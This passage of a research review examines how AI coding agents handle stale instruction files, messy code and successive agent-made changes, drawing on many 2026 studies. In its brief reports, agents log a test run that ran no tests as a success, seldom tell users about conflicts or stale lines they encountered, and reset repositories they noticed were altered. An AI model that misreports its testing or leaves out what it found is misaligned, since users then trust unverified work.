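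The evidence for this account is still indirect. The attacks in the training data are commands, unlike a line of code that calls `logger.info`. The habit may carry over to such code, but Xu and Wu didn't test this, for example by moving the same rule from the instruction file into tool output. The conflict test in *Harness-IF* comes closer. The nine models tested generally followed rules in system prompts, project files and user requests over conflicting rules in tool and skill descriptions, so the source of a rule does matter. But the test didn't include conflicts between instructions and code.

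Mohammadi's standard is harder to fit into the account. Claude Code and Codex CLI don't load a file called STYLE.md on their own, so the agents probably read the standard as tool output, just as they read the code. They still followed the standard over the code every time. The tasks did tell agents to reread the standard, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a higher-ranking instruction to give authority to tool output, so the result doesn't rule out the account. A simpler possibility is that agents follow an explicit rule because it states what to do, whereas code only shows what somebody once did. Mohammadi and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

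Even if the ranking is the cause, it doesn't require a model to follow an outdated instruction. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken. A model could reasonably suspect a mistake in a file that contradicts every module in the project, but GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed the file in 93.9% of its choices.

### One sentence that reverses the outcome

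The extra sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each disagreement in the final reply. Xu and Wu put it in the personal instruction file, which applies to all of a user's projects. With the sentence, 658 of 720 choices (91.4%) matched the code, with 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI. No agent rewrote existing code, and all 160 runs passed their tests and reported the conflicts they had found.

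The sentence in the personal file probably prevailed because it covers this exact situation, much as the strict requests in *ImpossibleBench* covered what agents should do when tests contradicted the specification. It has no more authority than the stale line in the project file, since both harnesses put the two files in the same message. The personal file comes first, and under the *Model Spec* the later of two conflicting instructions with equal authority prevails, which would favor the stale line. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may follow either when a personal rule and a project rule conflict.

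This also means that the remedy's success is weak evidence about why the agent had followed the stale line. Xu and Wu correctly predicted that the sentence would reverse the outcome, but anyone who thinks that models follow clear instructions would have predicted the same, whatever their explanation for the original outcome.

The remedy gives some support to the "skill issue" view, since one line of setup changed the result while the model and the project stayed the same. But most users won't think to write a rule for a conflict they don't know about. Xu and Wu suggest that harness makers put the rule in the system prompt, where every user would get it.

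### When the code is at fault

That suggestion is risky because the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects. When the code is at fault, following the same sentence would lead agents to the wrong choice. If a team decides to move from `print` to `logging` and records the decision in its instruction file before converting the old modules, agents that follow the sentence would keep writing `print`. In the first version of Mohammadi's experiment, where the standard was good and the code was bad, following it would have meant copying the bad code.

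The danger is greatest for security. In the `order_total` project, an agent that follows AGENTS.md writes the safe query. If Xu and Wu's sentence were added, an agent that took it literally would paste the customer's name into the query, as the existing code does. The sentence also resembles the instruction to "follow the same structure and code style" that *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested, which made agents copy more insecure code. It is an inference that Xu and Wu's sentence would make code less secure, because no study has tested this. Xu and Wu checked which conventions the new code followed and whether it passed the tests, but did not attack it.

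There are reasons to expect Xu and Wu's sentence to have a smaller effect than the style instruction did. It applies only where documentation and code disagree, so it should change little in a project whose files don't mention security. A model may also treat a safe query as a security requirement rather than a convention. And because the agent is told to list disagreements, a user would probably learn that the new query breaks the project's own rule, although only after the agent had written it.

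Adding "but write secure code" might not be enough. In the web-service experiment, a security reminder only partly offset the harm from flawed services when agents also had the style instruction. The researchers also note that an attacker could plant insecure examples in a project for agents to copy. A general rule to follow existing code over documentation would remove one defence against that.

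The sentence's request that the agent report every disagreement is useful whichever source is right, especially for Codex CLI, which otherwise mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. Telling the agent to follow the code over the instructions is safe only where the team trusts the code, such as in naming and logging. A team could limit that part of the sentence to those matters and leave security rules to the instruction file, but nobody has tested this version.

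### Stale lines in real projects

Correcting the file avoids this problem, but teams often don't update their instruction files. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after their first version. Even in the Codex CLI repository, AGENTS.md contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

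In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three stale instruction lines from active open-source projects, each naming a path that had moved. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code on 22 small bugs, most of which they had planted, and gave the agents the stale line, a corrected line or no line. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

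| Instruction | Stale line | Corrected line | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. A stale path differs from a stale convention because the agent finds that the folder is missing and searches for the new one. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 reached the right place, usually within a few steps. The line about code location had no effect because none of the tasks used to test it needed the file it named.

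Such an error can stay hidden, as it did at first in pyflow. The project's AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests, but the tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. When the folder is missing, pytest runs no tests and exits with an error. But the agents shortened its output with `tail` or `head`, and the shell reported that command's success instead of pytest's error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the first check after the fix ran no tests, yet Claude Code recorded it as a success. Those agents later noticed the problem and ran the real tests, but an agent that stopped at the false success would have delivered a fix it had not tested.

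The wasted effort was small. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons the researchers made. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. The bugs were also easy, and a missing check could matter more on harder work.

No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents encountered the problem in 133 runs and mentioned it in the final reply in only 21 of them. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the request was to fix a bug, but the next session then starts with the same wrong line, and the user may never hear about it.

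Removing the stale line only partly solved the problem. Without a test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out how to run the tests, and in aghub, agents guessed the old folder from the code's organisation. An accurate line did best in both experiments, which fits Mohammadi's finding that a bad convention file is worse than none. Deleting a stale line is a reasonable stopgap when nobody knows the right replacement.

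Tools can find some stale lines automatically. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for references to missing files and commands and proposes edits. Lopopolo reports that his team at OpenAI gave up on one large AGENTS.md because it "rots instantly" and agents couldn't tell which rules still held. The team cut the file to about 100 lines that point to other documents. A background agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. Such a search can detect that `tests/ifds` is gone, but it can't determine from the current code alone whether a rule requiring `print` is outdated or a decision the team has yet to carry out.

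## Whether messy code makes agents fail or only costs more

Existing code can be correct and safe but hard to work with, for example because functions run to hundreds of lines or the same logic appears in five files. Tornhill expects agents to break such code more often, but they might instead read more of it, use more tokens and reach the same result. Two companies that sell code-quality tools tested this in 2026 and seem to disagree. CodeScene found that most models broke messy code more often than clean code. SonarSource found that an agent succeeded equally often on both but used more tokens on the messy code.

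### Refactoring contest programs

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming contests, that is, to improve the programs' design without changing what they do. They measured correctness using the tests that the contests supply for every problem, and counted a refactoring as broken if any test failed afterwards.

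They sorted the programs by Code Health, a score out of 10 that CodeScene's software computes from the number and severity of "code smells", such as deeply nested loops, conditions that combine many tests and functions with too many arguments. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or more. Half of the programs were healthy. All had between 60 and 120 lines, so the healthy and unhealthy programs were roughly comparable in size.

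| Model | Healthy files broken (%) | Unhealthy files broken (%) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 3.8 | 5.2 | 0.73 (0.41 to 1.31) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 19.3 | 27.9 | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.77) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9 | 47.0 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.82) |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9 | 50.0 | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85) |
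| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3 | 59.4 | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.79) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5 | 62.8 | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) |

The relative risk is the share of healthy files that a model broke divided by the share of unhealthy files that it broke. For Qwen3 Coder this is 19.3 / 27.9 = 0.69, so the model was 31% less likely to break a healthy file than an unhealthy one. Across the five medium-sized models, the reduction ranged from 15% to 31%, and each model's reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

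Claude Sonnet's refactorings passed the tests for 86.77% of healthy files and 84.03% of unhealthy ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.439). But Sonnet's relative risk of 0.83 is within the range of the medium-sized models. The interval around it is wide because Sonnet is expensive and refactored only 1,000 of the files, about 500 in each group. By a standard power calculation, detecting a true gap of 2.7 points 80% of the time would take about 2,600 files in each group. Sonnet's result is therefore compatible with both no effect and the same proportional effect as the other models.

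When Sonnet ran as an agent in Claude Code, it broke about 5% of the healthy files and about 5% of the unhealthy ones, partly because it attempted less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and it couldn't test its work because the researchers had disabled its ability to run commands. It raised the Code Health of 25% of the unhealthy files while still passing the tests, compared with 69% when Sonnet worked on its own.

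Even for the medium-sized models, the score is of little use for predicting whether a single file will break. Borg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict breaks using Code Health, file length and how predictable the code was to the model. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance.

### The claim of 30% more defects

In the white paper *AI-Ready Code*, Tornhill summarises this research as a "+30% higher defect risk" when AI works on unhealthy code. He also writes that the risk rises by "at least 30%" and that the increase appeared "across the board". The research paper reports how much lower the risk is in healthy code, so the ratio has to be inverted to find how much higher it is in unhealthy code. For Qwen3 Coder, 1 / 0.69 is about 1.44, so it was 44% more likely to break an unhealthy file than a healthy one. The increase was 34% for Gemma and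 31% for gpt-oss, but 25% for GLM and 17% for Granite.

Thirty percent is therefore a fair middle value for the medium-sized models, but not a minimum. The direction was the same in all seven rows, so "across the board" is right in that sense, but the differences for Sonnet and Claude Code could be chance. A "defect" here is a contest program that failed its tests after one unreviewed refactoring, not a bug in a product.

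*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reused the same 5,000 programs, but only 38 scored below 7, too few to test Tornhill's forecast for the worst files.

### Repositories that differ only in cleanliness

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares six pairs of whole repositories. The two repositories in each pair behave alike but differ in how many SonarQube issues they contain. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. For three pairs, agents took clean private code from SonarSource and made a messier copy by merging helper functions into the code that called them, duplicating logic and adding dead code. They rejected any change that broke the tests. For the other three, agents took open-source projects and made a cleaner copy by working through SonarQube's list of issues.

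The table gives the cleaner version first and the messier version second, per thousand lines of code.

| Repository | How the pair was made | SonarQube issues | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sonar-sca | messier copy | 0.7 / 20.7 | 31 / 57 |
| sonar-caas-poc | messier copy | 0.6 / 27.2 | 180 / 219 |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | messier copy | 4.4 / 34.4 | 34 / 217 |
| commons-bcel | cleaner copy | 12.6 / 49.5 | 103 / 108 |
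| genie | cleaner copy | 1.3 / 10.8 | 22 / 24 |
| ckan | cleaner copy | 7.5 / 27.5 | 69 / 77 |

The researchers wrote 33 tasks and designed most of them to involve the parts of the code where the two versions differed most. Each request described only what a user of the program would see, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. One asked for a label on a timer to show which stage of launching a job had failed. Hidden tests called the program from outside, and a reference solution had to pass them in both versions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total.

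The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner versions and 92.1% in the messier ones. Even in sonarcloud-codedatalake, where the messier version was six times as complex, the cleaner version scored only 1.3 points higher. With scores above 90%, cleaner code had little room to help, but messier code could have lowered the scores considerably and did not.

In the cleaner versions, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited, which the researchers take as a sign that it doubted its earlier edits less.

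The saving varied widely between tasks. The agent read 10.7% fewer tokens in the cleaner version on tasks that spanned several modules, but 1.8% more on tasks inside one dense piece of code. On six control tasks, which used parts of the code that were identical in both versions, it read 3.8% more in the cleaner version, so a difference of that size can arise by chance. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 took fewer tokens in the cleaner version and 11 took more. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 44% of the time. The most expensive of ten identical runs typically cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. The saving is plausible, but 7% is a rough estimate.

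Two tasks suggest when cleaning up code reduces the number of tokens an agent reads. The messier version of commons-bcel, a library for reading compiled Java programs, handled every kind of instruction in two functions several hundred lines long. The cleanup split each into about ten named helpers. The agent could then search for the right name, and it read 35% fewer tokens, although the files were no shorter. In genie, the cleanup moved the code surrounding the job-launching logic into new functions but left the logic itself unchanged. The agent read 8% more tokens because it had more places to look.

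Comments could also have affected the result, since one cleaner version had about 8,000 more comment lines than the messier one. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four of the pairs and reran the tasks, five times per version. The saving in sonarcloud-codedatalake stayed at about 30%. Two pairs that had shown no saving now showed savings of 8.5% and 18%, and genie still showed none.

The study didn't run the repository's existing tests on the agent's finished work, so it doesn't show whether the agent's changes broke something else in the messier versions. It also didn't run SonarQube on the code the agent wrote, so it doesn't show how maintainable that code was.

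### The cost of reading messy code

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) took 465 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that agents had written for 246 open-source projects. Four agents reviewed each one for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing any results, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards because it favored the CodeHealth metric.

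They compared pull requests of the same size in the same programming language. Each extra point of Code Health in the changed files was associated with 6.1% fewer tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4.8% fewer for Qwen3.6 35B and 3.5% fewer for Claude Sonnet 5. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, a gap that corresponds to 22% to 35% fewer tokens for the healthy one. These scores go much lower than those of the contest programs. On unhealthy code the reviewing agents took more turns but wrote no more comments. Nobody checked whether the comments were right, so the results show a difference in token use but not whether unhealthy code made the reviews worse.

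File size could explain the whole link between Code Health and token use. The median file behind the score had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one, and the link disappeared for all three models once the researchers adjusted for file size. They argue that long files are usually a product of poor design, so adjusting for length removes part of what Code Health measures. That is reasonable, but generated code and data tables are long too, and the researchers can't distinguish these from badly designed files with their data. This evidence gives a team no reason to expect that raising its score without shortening its files will make reviews use fewer tokens. The commons-bcel task is a small counterexample, since better-named functions saved tokens there without shortening the files.

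Wirdemann and colleagues also counted tokens when they had Qwen3 Coder 30B write unit tests for 24,620 contest programs in Python, Java and C++. In Java, the prompts for the least healthy programs contained about 45% more tokens than the prompts for the healthiest, and in C++ they contained 44% more. The model read each program once, in a single call, so the count reflects how much text a messy program contains, not how much extra work an agent would do on it.

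They also measured test quality with a mutation score, the share of small deliberate changes to a program that its tests detect. The score rose weakly with Code Health, with correlations of 0.18 in Python, 0.21 in Java and 0.34 in C++. In Python the correlation was no longer significant after they controlled for program length. The share of each program that the tests ran had almost no relation to Code Health in Java and only a weak one in Python and C++.

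### Mess that does cause failures

Gilboy found a possible complexity threshold above which agents fail more often. He took nine small tasks, had a model make the starting code worse five times in a row, and ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on every version. The agents solved 80.9% of the tasks overall. The total number of code smells and the average complexity had no relation to success. But agents succeeded 81.9% of the time when the most complex function scored 9 or less, and 56.2% of the time when it scored higher. Gilboy picked this threshold after seeing the results, and if these percentages cover the same attempts as the overall figure, only about one attempt in 25 was above it. The threshold is therefore tentative but worth testing. Cost rose with average complexity on eight of the nine tasks.

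Researchers with no code-quality product to sell have found larger effects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*RepoMirage*, 2026) rearranged the repositories of SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, renamed the file that needed the fix, and placed near-copies with altered details beside it. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Agents spent more of their steps searching and often kept exploring when they should have started editing.

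Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Trivedi and Schmitt tested, fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. It ran in a simpler harness and on different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but one obvious difference is the kind of mess. The messier copies in the SonarSource pairs had longer functions and repeated code, and an agent could usually still find the right place by searching for a relevant term. The decoys in *RepoMirage* led searches to the wrong place. Few teams plant decoys, but many leave an abandoned copy of a module beside the one in use, which could mislead a search in the same way.

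*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested milder changes. A program randomly swapped the branches of conditions, renamed local variables, split text strings and inserted code that never runs. Some of that dead code carried names from the bug report, so a search would find it. The researchers had to limit how many files received it, because agents otherwise often noticed the changes and reset the repository. Across 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, success fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in six. Token cost rose by as much as 23%, even where success hardly changed. Most of the harm came from a few of the 54 tasks.

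### Why the studies differ

The results of CodeScene and SonarSource conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different failures. The contest tests check that old behaviour survives a change, while SonarSource's hidden tests check that a new feature works. An agent could pass SonarSource's tests while breaking something nearby, which is the kind of failure Borg and colleagues counted. The equal pass rates therefore don't show whether agents cause more regressions in messy repositories.

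The tasks also differ. A model refactoring a tangled function has to rewrite it, whereas an agent adding a label to a timer can work around most of the tangled code. In the contest study, the models called directly had to return the whole program in one response and couldn't run it. The SonarSource agent could build the project, see what failed and repair it. Repairs take extra steps, so some problems that would have caused failures in the contest study may only have added tokens in the SonarSource runs. The agent returned to edited files 34% less often in the cleaner code, which fits this explanation, but neither team tested it.

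Borg and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation, suggesting that more capable models tolerate unhealthy code better. Stronger models break fewer files, whether healthy or unhealthy, so the same proportional penalty adds fewer failures. The increase was 15 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Sonnet. It is unclear whether the proportional penalty also shrinks, because Sonnet's relative risk is no closer to 1 than Granite's. In *RepoMirage*, the two models with the highest original scores lost the fewest points, about 12 and 13, against 20 for the weakest. But Mahmud and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was sometimes affected more than weaker models, and that a Qwen model was among the most robust in one harness and the most fragile in another. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found a cost penalty even for Sonnet 5 and say that the largest current models remain untested.

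The routing system *Triage* (2026) turns the idea about model strength into a design. It sends a task on healthy code to a cheap model and runs it again on a strong one if a check fails. Let the cheap model cost c, the strong one C, and let f be the cheap model's failure rate. Trying the cheap model first costs c + fC on average, which is less than C when

```
1 − f > c / C
```

In Qwen3 Coder's results, for example, 1 − f is 0.81 for healthy files and 0.72 for unhealthy ones, so Code Health would change the decision only if the cheap model's price were between 72% and 81% of the strong model's. At half the price, the cheap model should go first on both kinds of file. The rule assumes that the check catches every failure, which is least likely in a messy project with few tests.

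All the companies involved, including Sourcery, would benefit from evidence that messy code makes agents fail or cost more. CodeScene employs authors of the refactoring, review-cost and test-generation studies, and SonarSource used its own analyser to define "clean" in its pairs. SonarSource's finding that cleanliness made no difference to success is more credible because a difference would have helped sell SonarQube. The token saving it reported deserves more caution because the same team chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote every task. The independent experiments also support a cost penalty, but they used rearranged code that no analyser had scored, so they can't confirm that a better SonarQube or Code Health score would save the same amount.

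## Whether flaws build up over successive agent changes

Lopopolo and Thomas expect small flaws to compound as agents build on earlier agents' work. This could happen if, for example, agents copy flaws from existing code. Most of the experiments so far can't test this because they stop after one change. Testing it requires following a chain of changes, and finding the cause also requires knowing how the same tasks would have gone on better code.

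### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing whether flaws build up as an agent repeatedly changes its own code. It has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in all. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later stage it gets a new specification and the folder it left behind, but no record of its earlier conversations. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it cannot see the tests. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. Stage 1 covers Python files, stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its design to Python at stage 1 will have to rewrite much of it later.

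The researchers measured two aspects of maintainability at every stage. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already too complex:

```
mass of a function = CC × √lines
erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
```

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a function. `order_total` has 3 paths and 9 lines, so its mass is 3 × √9 = 9. Suppose the project's other functions have a combined mass of 28 and none has more than 10 paths, so erosion is 0. Over several tasks, agents add discounts, currencies and more countries inside `order_total` until it has 12 paths and 36 lines. Its mass is then 12 × √36 = 72, and erosion is 72 / (72 + 28) = 72%. If the agents had put each addition in its own small function, erosion would still be 0.

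Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with at least 10 paths rose from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had replaced a standard library call for reading command-line options with a loop that repeats the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Nearly all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication like this, since the wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more frequent.

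No agent solved every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. The share of stages where the code passed the tests of basic behaviour fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The later stages may be harder, so this drop doesn't show that erosion caused the failures.

Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects to see whether human-written code changes over time in the same way.

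| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Rise in erosion per step, in points | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Rise in verbosity per step, in points | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Human code erodes too, but the table probably exaggerates how much faster agents' code erodes. A step is a whole new stage for the agents but a sampled commit for the human projects, and a commit can be a one-line fix. The people also wrote different programs, had reviewers, and often had years to tidy up, while the researchers told the agents only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies.

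### Better instructions, same growth

Orlanski and colleagues then ran three OpenAI models with a prompt that listed patterns of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. The figures are percentages, and the erosion and verbosity figures are averages over all stages.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, with list | Verbosity, plain prompt | Verbosity, with list | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, with list |
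|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64 | 42 | 46 | 31 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 28 | 33 | 24 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 21 | 32 | 21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

A prompt that made the agent write a plan first also helped, but less. With either prompt, the programs started cleaner but then got worse at about the usual pace, an average of 1.3 points per stage. Only GPT-5.4 with the list produced code that improved between the first stage and the last.

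The lower starting level still helps, because at 1.3 points per stage, a 28-point advantage like GPT-5.5's would take more than 20 stages to disappear, and the longest problem has eight stages. The result also looks better than Kadam's, where a general instruction about quality made maintainability slightly worse. This prompt named specific patterns, some of which the verbosity score probably also counts.

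The two prompts raised the price of a stage by 12.1% on average and may have reduced correctness. GPT-5.5 passed 18 stages with the list, compared with 29 with the plain prompt. However, the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, so luck may account for part of that drop.

### The same task on human and agent code

In *SlopCodeBench*, every agent continues from its own work, so the benchmark can't show whether that work made the next task harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using SWE-bench and similar benchmarks. They took each project as it stood before a real change, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests and still failed the tests for the upcoming change. The same model then attempted that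 change twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers' original.

The comparison with human code keeps nearly everything else the same: the follow-up request, the model that carries it out, the hidden tests, the rest of the project, and the names and arguments of the functions. Both versions also pass the same existing tests. The human code still has two advantages, because models may remember it from training and its developers wrote the hidden tests with their own version in mind.

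The table shows each model's success rate on agent code minus its success rate on human code, in percentage points, for the tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
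| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates were 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and equal or higher in the other four. Several of these differences amount to only one or two tasks, including GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench (two tasks) and every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual (one task each). Over all 406 tasks, GLM solved 39 fewer on agent code, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number. The average loss across the four models is about 5.5 points.

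To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined the tasks where only one of the two versions led to success. Changes in how a function checks its input or handles errors predicted which version that would be, but differences in complexity and length between the human and agent functions didn't. When the agent's version differed in its input checks or error handling, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

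For example, suppose the developers' `order_total` raises an error for an unknown customer, the agent's version returns 0, and no test covers the case, so both versions pass. If the next request is to show a message when the customer doesn't exist, a solution that relies on the error works on the developers' code and fails on the agent's. But a language model acting as judge traced the failing test to such a difference in only 20.6% of failures on agent code, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the rest.

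### Inherited test failures

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains of changes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They collected 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and checked that the developers' changes kept the tests for earlier changes passing. Agents then attempted the second and third tasks, once from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the agents' own. Five systems, including Claude Code, ran with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

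The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), close to the average loss in the experiment by Patel and colleagues. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, though this is a very short chain. Pan and colleagues also applied a stricter measure of correctness that requires the new task's tests and those of all earlier tasks to pass. The table gives the percentage of attempts that met it.

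| State of the agent's earlier work | Pairs | From developers' changes | From the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because an inherited failure counts against the agent until someone repairs it. But in the same group, agents solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. In one sequence, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let the main class accept strings too. The agent reused the faulty split from its earlier code and failed again. It succeeded on this task when it started from the developers' version.

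The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's earlier work passed all its tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave behind consists mainly of failing tests and that little of it comes from code that is hard to maintain. A modest penalty is still possible, though. After the researchers removed tasks that an earlier change had already solved, agents did 1.1 points worse on the new task alone, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 better.

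The agents also never saw the tests they were failing. If a project keeps its tests in the repository, the next agent could notice and fix the failures, so the 14-point loss on the stricter measure applies best to behaviour that no visible test covers.

It is unclear why Patel and colleagues found a penalty even though their agent code passed the existing tests. Their benchmarks use well-known projects, where a model could do better with the original code because it remembers it, while Pan and colleagues' typical project has under 2,000 lines. The models differ too, and GPT-5 showed no overall penalty. Both studies found that the complexity and size of the inherited agent code didn't predict when the next task would fail. In both, what the inherited code did mattered more than how tidy it was. This fits the matched-pair result on clean code, where tidying affected the resources used far more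 than the success of the work.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, in which developers extended other people's programs without using AI themselves. Whether an AI assistant had helped to write the original program made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of the result. This is reassuring about a single handover with the assistants of 2025, but the experiment did not test a series of handovers.

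### Projects that adopted agents

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in each outcome after a project adopts Cursor and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that did not, in this case 1,380 of them. The result is the effect of Cursor if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trends.

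Static-analysis warnings rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. The amount of new code jumped in the first two months, then fell back to its usual level. Most of the rise in warnings seems to come from the projects' growth, because larger programs have more warnings. In a second analysis that followed code size more closely, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. In the same analysis, projects with more warnings and complexity added less code the following month, the kind of compounding that Thomas and Lopopolo describe. A Cursor settings file shows only that someone on the project tried the tool, and the agents of that period were weaker than today's.

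*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies the same method to agents that open pull requests themselves. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, and the increases lasted after any gain in speed had faded.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 608 projects before and after their first recorded AI chat and found no broad decline in quality. Automatic checks failed 29.1% of the time before and 27.4% after, and bug fixes did not reliably rise once the researchers allowed for trends over time. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure complexity. It mostly measured correctness, while He and colleagues measured maintainability, so both results can be right.

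Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked individual flaws across 302,600 commits that name an AI tool as author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 projects. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version.

- Of the problems they could trace, 22.7% were still there.
- The commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, 439,817 against 432,748.
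- They added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

In projects where people also review and repair the code, agents don't clearly make maintainability worse, but they may be leaving a growing number of security problems in the code. About the same share of problems remained in the code whether they were more than nine months old (22.8%) or less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that teams fix most problems early or not at all. Liu and colleagues didn't track human commits in the same way, so we can't tell from their figures whether people leave fewer problems behind.

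Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to make that comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will have agents redo repairs that developers made before 2021 and compare how fast technical debt grows from release to release. They have published their hypotheses and methods but no results yet.

### Two accounts from practice

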